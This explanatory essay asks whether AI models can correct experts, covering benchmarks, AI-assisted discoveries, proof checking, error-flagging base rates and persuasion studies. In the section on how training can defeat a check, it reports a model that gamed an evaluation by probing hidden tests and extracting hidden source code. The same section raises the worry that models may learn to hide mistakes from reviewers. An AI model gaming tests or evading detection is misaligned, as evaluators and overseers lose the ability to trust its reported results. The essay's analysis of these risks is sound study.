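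The failure to infer hidden objects matters more for overturning a theory than a wrong exponent would. Neptune and atoms were both hidden when scientists first proposed them. A model that can adjust a formula but cannot infer hidden objects would miss many of the most important corrections.

These benchmarks usually reveal, in effect, that there is a strange law to find, whereas a real scientist has to notice it without being told. The simulated rooms in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) come closer to the scientist's situation. One room has ordinary physics, with three movable balls and a gray tile that does nothing. Fourteen other rooms each change one law. The ordinary room is useful because any new law a model reports there is made up. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) controls how much background information a model gets before it starts,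 which could help show when prior knowledge gets in the way.

Worlds like these might be more useful for training than for testing. A simulator of our own world can't expose its designers' mistakes, but if the laws vary from one training world to the next, a model will usually get no reward for reciting Newton's. Training would then favour models that check what they have been taught, and including some worlds with familiar laws would discourage them from rejecting everything. This seems the most direct answer to the complaint that nobody trains models to disagree.

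Training a model to discover invented laws would still have limits. Most of these laws are variations on equations that people already use, and designers can only hide structures they have thought of. The model might become excellent only at finding the kinds of surprises that physicists know how to program.

### Claims from current research

Models have also begun to contribute to research, but it can be hard to tell how much. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then asked whether the credit was deserved (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

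The two accounts can both be true, because a model can help with a discovery after people have told it a lot. But if the group is right, the result is much weaker evidence that Claude can find things by itself. This is the leakage problem again, this time through conversations instead of misdated books. Settling the question would require knowing what the group told Claude and whether any of it reached the Claude that worked on the enzymes. Even if Claude did all the work itself, a new enzyme system would add to biology without overturning a theory.

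In physics, models have corrected people on a smaller scale. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems. When some of its answers differed from the experts' solutions, researchers rechecked those solutions and found subtle calculation errors in some of them. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a similar audit at Yale. Physicists examined 250 answers that benchmarks had marked wrong and found that only 12 contained physics errors by the model. The rest were marked wrong because of faulty questions, wrong reference answers or bad grading.

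These corrections are real, but they fixed calculations within accepted theories. People had also posed the problems clearly. For the gluon result of February 2026, the physicist Andrew Strominger deliberately chose a problem that he and his colleagues understood well enough to explain to a model, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). In another experiment, described by Sky News Arabia, a researcher let ChatGPT and Claude choose their own topic in high-energy physics. The models wrote a draft paper within hours, and people then spent weeks checking it.

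### Experiments as a reward

An experiment is the best verifier for a scientific theory, but reinforcement learning needs many results. If a model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 questions and each attempt took one night to test, a single laboratory would need about 44 years to score them all.

Automation helps when machines can control every input and output of an experiment. At Yale, Claude controls the shape of laser pulses that strike a rubidium atom and collects the data. The News International reports that one night can produce as much as a week of human work. The physicist Logan Wright uses this kind of setup and wants to build more. Automation would not have helped in 1915, when testing general relativity meant waiting for an eclipse.

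Measurement error can also cause the wrong theory to be rewarded. Einstein's finished theory predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A Newtonian calculation gives about half that, 0.87. Suppose Einstein's prediction is right and the reward goes to whichever prediction is closer to the measurement. If the measurement has a typical error of 0.9 arcseconds, the Newtonian prediction will be rewarded about 31% of the time. Averaging nine independent measurements reduces the typical error to 0.3 arcseconds and the chance of rewarding the wrong theory to about 7%. Averaging would not remove an error that affects all nine measurements in the same way, such as one caused by a warped telescope mirror.

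Researchers running the Einstein test could avoid the wait by using results from after the cutoff as the reward. The eclipse measurements of 1919 would work especially well, because a model that copied Einstein's 1911 paper would get them wrong. That paper predicted that the sun would bend starlight by only about 0.83 arcseconds, since Einstein had not yet worked out the full theory.

Correctly predicting a result the model has never seen is also better evidence for a theory than matching one it has. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) contrasts the eclipse with the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. Einstein's theory gave the right figure for Mercury without any adjustment, but a model rewarded for matching known data could adjust a bad theory until it fitted. Hiding some data prevents this only if the model gets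 few chances to guess, because a thousand scored guesses at the same hidden number would in effect reveal it.

### Theories that make the same predictions

Even unlimited, noiseless experiments can't show which of two theories is right if both predict the same results. Lorentz's theory, for example, predicted the same results as special relativity. Like most physicists of his time, Lorentz thought that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, as sound travels through air.

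If so, the Earth's motion through the ether should have affected how long light took to travel in different directions. Suppose a laboratory moves through the ether at speed v, and light goes to a mirror at distance L and back. If c is the speed of light, the trip takes

(2L ÷ c) ÷ (1 − v²/c²) along the direction of motion

(2L ÷ c) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²) across it

At 60% of the speed of light, the first trip takes 1.5625 times as long as it would at rest, and the second takes 1.25 times as long. The Earth moves far more slowly, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had an instrument sensitive enough to detect the difference. In 1887 they found nothing like what the ether theory predicted.

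Lorentz explained this by proposing that motion through the ether shortens objects by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²) in their direction of motion. At 60% of the speed of light the factor is 0.8, and 1.5625 × 0.8 = 1.25, so the two trips take the same time. After further work by Lorentz and Poincaré, the theory also predicted that moving clocks run slow by the right amount. The theory still included the ether, but no experiment could reveal how fast anyone was moving through it.

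Einstein began with two principles: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and they all measure the same speed of light. He derived the same shortening of moving objects and slowing of moving clocks from these principles, without an ether. In his theory, these effects occur because observers in relative motion measure space and time differently, not because anything squeezes the moving object.

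Since the equations are the same, a reward for accurate predictions can't distinguish the theories. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to explain the measurements, four of which give Lorentz's theory and four Einstein's. All eight earn the same score, so the scores don't train the model to prefer either theory, and more data would not help. The test that Benrimoh and Harel propose would also have trouble distinguishing them, because if a system rediscovered Lorentz's theory, its answer could be defended as formally equivalent to Einstein's.

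Even if nobody can ever measure a difference between Einstein's theory and Lorentz's, the choice between them mattered for later physics. Einstein's attempt to extend the principle of relativity led him to general relativity, and Lorentz's theory gave much less reason to look for such a theory.

### Whether a reward could favour the better theory

Physicists had reasons to prefer Einstein's theory besides its predictions. He opened his 1905 paper with a magnet and a coil of wire. Moving either one past the other produces the same current, but the accepted theory explained the current in two different ways, depending on which was moving with respect to the ether. Einstein thought the difference was only in the explanation. His theory needed just one explanation, and it did not need the ether, which nobody could detect.

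Economy of this kind is fairly easy to turn into a reward. One method gives the best score to the theory with the smallest total of

bits needed to state the theory + bits needed to record where the data depart from it

Suppose special relativity takes 1,000 bits to state. Lorentz's theory needs the same equations and also the Earth's velocity through the ether, which might take three numbers of 10 bits each. If describing how the data differ from either theory's predictions takes another 50,000 bits, special relativity is preferred because its total is 51,000 bits and Lorentz's is 51,030.

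But the count depends on the language used to write the theories. Lorentz's theory might be shorter in a language that already had a short word for "at rest in the ether" and needed a long definition for "the same for every observer". Enough data will usually outweigh such effects if the theories make different predictions, but if the predictions are identical, any amount of data adds equally to both totals, and the choice of language can decide the result. People find an idea simple partly because they are used to it, so physicists of 1900 would probably have chosen a language that suited the ether.

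Shalyt and colleagues favour training AI systems to look for simple theories but warn that some subjects may not have one. Protein folding might be an example, since AI predicts it well but nobody has found a short formula for it. A system rewarded for simplicity there could produce a theory that was simple but wrong.

They also point to symmetry, which guided much of twentieth-century physics. A theory has a symmetry if some change of viewpoint leaves its laws the same, and a computer can check this. In special relativity, an observer moving at speed v replaces the position x and time t of an event with

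x′ = (x − vt) ÷ √(1 − v²)

t′ = (t − vx) ÷ √(1 − v²)

in units where light has a speed of 1. The quantity x² − t² should stay the same. For an event at x = 5 and t = 3, it is 25 − 9 = 16. An observer moving at 0.6 gets x′ = (5 − 1.8) ÷ 0.8 = 4 and t′ = (3 − 3) ÷ 0.8 = 0, which again gives 16. Software for algebra can prove this for every event and every speed at once.

Shalyt and colleagues propose letting a model try out provisional principles in such software. The model would work out their consequences, compare them with the data and each other, and treat contradictions as errors to reduce. This could give a useful reward long before an experiment was possible. For example, it could have caught the mistake about weak gravity that delayed Einstein and Grossmann.

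Choosing the symmetry is harder. Newton's mechanics also had a symmetry, with a different rule for changing viewpoint, and Einstein had to decide which of the two to give up. A program told to preserve Newton's symmetry would have penalized Einstein's theory. A symmetry check also wouldn't distinguish Einstein's theory from Lorentz's, whose equations pass it equally well.

Leslie suggests that great scientists follow convictions that go beyond their data. Kepler believed that the Sun had to be central, and Faraday believed that the forces of nature were fundamentally one. Such beliefs helped them search, but people remember the ones that worked. Kepler was just as convinced, wrongly, that the spacing of the planets followed the five regular solids, such as the cube. Rewarding a model for having strong convictions would encourage mistaken ones as well as useful ones.

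The best reason to prefer Einstein's theory was that it went on to explain more, and researchers could perhaps reward an AI for this too. AlphaGo Zero learned to value unfinished positions from how games with similar positions ended, and a system could likewise learn to value a theory by what it later helped to explain. Researchers could try this on a small scale in invented worlds. They could let a model form a theory of one set of phenomena, then reveal another set and give more reward to theories that needed less revision. The second set might distinguish between theories that predicted the first equally well.

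Nobody knows whether a sense of which ideas will be fruitful in a simulated world would carry over to the real one. Shalyt and colleagues regard this sense as the main thing that AI lacks. In their view, new ideas are easy to produce, and the hard part is estimating which will be worth years of work. Scientists rarely write down how they make these estimates, so a model has little to imitate. According to Sky News Arabia, the physicist Suvrat Raju also thinks current models lack the scientific taste to choose a question worth studying.

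Quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, already presents this problem. It has several candidate theories, and no experiment has shown which is correct. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published another, an 83-page proposal for gravity in empty space that he developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), Chandrasekaran claims that his theory gives finite answers where calculations normally give infinite ones, and that it reproduces both Einstein's equations at low energies and the known formula for the entropy of black holes. Sam Altman praised the work. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt.

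Any successful theory of quantum gravity would be expected to reproduce Einstein's equations and the entropy formula, so even if the mathematics is right, this result gives little reason to choose this theory over its rivals. A prediction that differed from theirs would be more useful, if someone could build an instrument to test it.

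## How people could tell a correction from a mistake

When a model contradicts experts, either side may be wrong. People have several ways to find out which, and these differ widely in how much they prove and how much work they take.

### Counterexamples, proofs and experiments

A small counterexample is the best case, because it is easy to check and almost impossible to dispute. According to Ramos and colleagues, Lean checks of the Jacobian counterexample appeared the day it was announced. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have since verified it.

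With evidence like this, it hardly matters who presents it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao, a Fields medallist, counts 1,299 equations that such a map has to satisfy, but his own formula, 21 × 20 × 19 ÷ 6 − 1, gives 1,329. The slip doesn't affect his argument. Anyone with a calculator could show him the error, and neither would have to trust the other.

Few disputed beliefs can be disproved by a single example, though. Formal proofs can handle much longer arguments. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from its definitions and axioms, barring a bug in the small part of Lean that does the checking. Readers don't have to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

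Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so by convention 0 − 1 is 0. If somebody writes "n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n" while thinking of ordinary subtraction, Lean will accept a proof that the statement is false, because 0 isn't less than 0. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't refute anything people believe. A model that is rewarded for every refutation could learn to look for such mismatches.

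A recent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how little people may have left to check. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean in eleven days, and that people wrote only one line of it, the statement of the theorem. The proof runs to 13 million lines, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool.

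People only need to read the line that states the theorem and the definitions it depends on. Reading all 13 million lines would take about 450 days at one line a second, eight hours a day. They have to read the statement carefully, because if it left out the word "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would refute it. In *FLT*, on his blog Xena, Buzzard explains that the agents followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof, so mathematicians already had good reason to believe the theorem. A formal proof would matter much more if it contradicted what mathematicians believed.

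The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers and powers, but a statement about moving fluids depends on many definitions. People may also disagree about which question they meant to ask. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September concerned a fluid pushed by an outside force. The official prize problem allows such a force, but the question without one is still open. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the announcement a milestone but says only that a major problem "may finally have been resolved".

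If nobody has formalized an argument, experts have to read it. Wiles's proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's account of the formalization. A referee's questions had exposed a serious gap in the proof he first announced in 1993, and he needed about a year to get around it. But readers get tired and tend to skip steps that look routine, and only a few people may know enough to read a given proof.

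In the sciences, a well-reasoned argument can still have a false conclusion, so somebody has to test it by experiment, and preferably somebody else should repeat the experiment with different equipment. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory 730 kilometres away in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The result contradicted special relativity, and the effect was about six times the estimated error. Within months the team found that a badly connected optical cable had upset its timing, and another experiment in the same laboratory measured neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. A model that predicted faster-than-light neutrinos in 2011 would have earned a reward grounded in experiment, and more data from the faulty setup would only have made the wrong result look more certain.

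### Errors in accepted answers

A model that disagrees with an answer key may also be right more often than people expect. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid.

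Epoch AI promised a thorough human review before it changed any scores. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42%. Some of these problems may have been badly worded rather than had a wrong answer in the key. But a model that solved one of them correctly could well have lost a point for contradicting the experts who wrote it.

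Published papers contain many mistakes too. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective ones, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs and numbers in the text that don't match a table. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes and another reviewed the list to remove false alarms. This checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper in 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues.

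The researchers then examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). In one case, a paper reported training a model on the first 15 million pairs of a dataset that contains only about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the real size in training.

This is a high rate, but the researchers confirmed the flags themselves. They had also chosen papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, so the rate may differ for papers in general. Most of the mistakes were minor, and the researchers judged 86 of the 263 to be potentially serious. The checker also missed 40% of the 90 errors that Bianchi and colleagues planted in copies of five of their own papers. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an earlier test by Liu and Shah, in which language models found the planted error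 in 7 of 13 papers.

These are mostly corrections of slips, which the papers' authors would presumably accept as soon as they saw them. It is much harder to correct a claim that a whole field still believes after careful thought.

### Why most of a good model's flags could be wrong

The checker's flags were mostly right partly because mistakes in papers are common. Errors are presumably much rarer among claims that experts have accepted for decades, so a much larger share of the checker's flags on those claims would probably be wrong.

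Suppose 100 of 10,000 accepted claims are false, and a model flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It will flag 90 false claims and 495 true ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right. An expert who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right about 85% of the time but would miss all 90 corrections.

Nobody knows the real figures, so the table shows the share of flags that are right under different assumptions. In every case, the model catches 90% of false claims.

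| Share of accepted claims that are false | Model flags 5% of true claims | Model flags 0.5% of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more errors. In the original example, even if a model caught all 100 false claims, only 17% of the claims it flagged would be false.

A low share of correct flags can be acceptable if each flag is quick to check. If every flag came with a counterexample that took five minutes to check, one person could go through all 585 in about 49 hours and keep the 90 corrections. If checking each flag took an expert a full day instead, each correction would take an average of six and a half days to find, and most people would probably stop long before the end.

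### How training can defeat a check

The example assumes that the rate of false alarms stays the same, but training can raise it. Suppose a model earns a reward whenever a reviewer accepts one of its corrections. Out of 1,000 attempts, one contains a real correction and ten contain mistakes that the reviewer misses. All eleven earn the same reward, so training reinforces the mistakes as well as the correction. The reviewer then accepts more of the model's work, and the model appears to be improving.

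This is reward hacking again, and it can fool professional testers as well as automatic graders. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

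The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust, and the 95% confidence interval for the middle figure runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. A tester who hadn't noticed the cheating would have got the highest figure and might have announced a huge advance.

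METR did notice. OpenAI had also caught the model misbehaving and told METR about it, which METR found reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would catch more dangerous tendencies too, such as systematically seeking power. It would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The same goes for a model that corrects people. If reviewers find fewer mistakes in its arguments after more training, the model may be making fewer mistakes or hiding them better. (OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change any.)

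### Whether being convinced is good evidence

Sometimes the only verifier is a person who reads the argument and decides whether it is convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to distrust that verifier. In the study, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them.

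The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the positions they thought they could argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate experiment, an AI had more than three times as much effect on donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

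The AI seems to have won largely by saying more. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

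The participants discussed politics with a stranger for about 14 minutes, so the study doesn't show that an AI could talk mathematicians into a false theorem. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a particular line. Among participants contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Even so, a reader shouldn't give much weight to being convinced. The correction in the earlier example had a 15% chance of being right. If the model would convince 60% of readers when the correction is right and 50% when it is wrong, a convinced reader should raise that chance only to about 17%. Passing a check that accepts 99% of right corrections and 1% of wrong ones would raise it to about 95%. Without such a check, it might at least help to have the model make one claim at a time, with its evidence, and give the reader time to look it up.

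### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians can check claims better than almost anyone, and many of them are worried too. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a working group published on 2 June, warns that AI can produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. It adds that formal proofs don't remove the problem, because somebody has to translate between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,100 people had signed it by 11 June, when Harris, who co-wrote it, explained the reasons for it in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026).

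The declaration calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, supply formal proofs where feasible, and take full responsibility for the correctness of what they publish. It also calls for results to be peer reviewed, not just publicized in press releases, and advises governments to consult experts instead of relying on companies' announcements.

The reviewers' workload seems to be growing. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Some of that rise may come from people starting to disclose their AI use, as the declaration asked.

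Timothy Gowers attended the workshop that led to the Leiden Declaration but didn't sign it, though he is glad it exists and agrees with most of its recommendations. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he argues that unreliable proofs are becoming less of a problem, because the best models make fewer things up and software is getting better at turning ordinary proofs into formal ones. He had just used such a system to formalize a complicated paper without needing to know any Lean. He also isn't fond of the journal system, and would see it as a benefit if the number of AI-written papers made it unsustainable.

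He is probably right that software will take over most of the checking of steps. That doesn't fully answer the declaration's point about translation, because someone who can't read Lean can't confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind. They would have to ask an expert or trust another model.

Gowers worries more that people will stop spending the years it takes to become experts. The literature could then grow enormously while nobody understood it. He suggests giving most of the credit for an AI's proof to whoever works through it and explains it to others, not to whoever typed the prompt. This would also help with corrections, because a model can't correct mathematicians who no longer understand their theorems.

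### History, ethics and politics

Historians can check some corrections quite well. For centuries popes cited the Donation of Constantine, a document in which the Roman emperor supposedly gave them authority over the western empire. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla argued that it was a forgery, partly because it used words, such as "satraps" for officials, that didn't belong in a Roman document of Constantine's time. A model trained on most surviving Latin might be very good at spotting such words, and people could check its findings by comparing each word with texts of known date.

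A new explanation of why the Western Roman Empire fell would be much harder to check. Nobody can rerun the fifth century without the invasions, and the same documents can support several explanations. Historians could withhold some newly found letters or inscriptions from the model and see whether its account predicted their contents. This would test some of the details, but perhaps not the explanation itself.

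Ethics has no comparable evidence to dig up. Aristotle defended slavery, and so did many educated people long after him. If they had rated a model's answers, they would have trained it to agree. A model might still have pointed out that they allowed others to be treated in ways they condemned for themselves. But they could have removed that contradiction by inventing a difference between themselves and the people they enslaved, as many did. Measurements of radioactive decay eventually showed who was wrong in the dispute between Kelvin and Darwin, but no instrument can show who is wrong about slavery. If a model now told people that they were badly wrong about eating meat, they would have little except its arguments and their own reactions to judge the claim by.

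Political disputes usually mix facts with values. Economists can study whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for better pay depends on values. A model that doesn't separate the two questions could present a preference as a correction. Politics is also among the subjects on which Grokipedia differed most from Wikipedia.

People can protect themselves a little by asking the same model to argue the opposite side as hard as it can. If both arguments convince them, they were probably persuaded mostly by the model's skill. But this test only helps if the model argues both sides equally well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could sway a public debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for.
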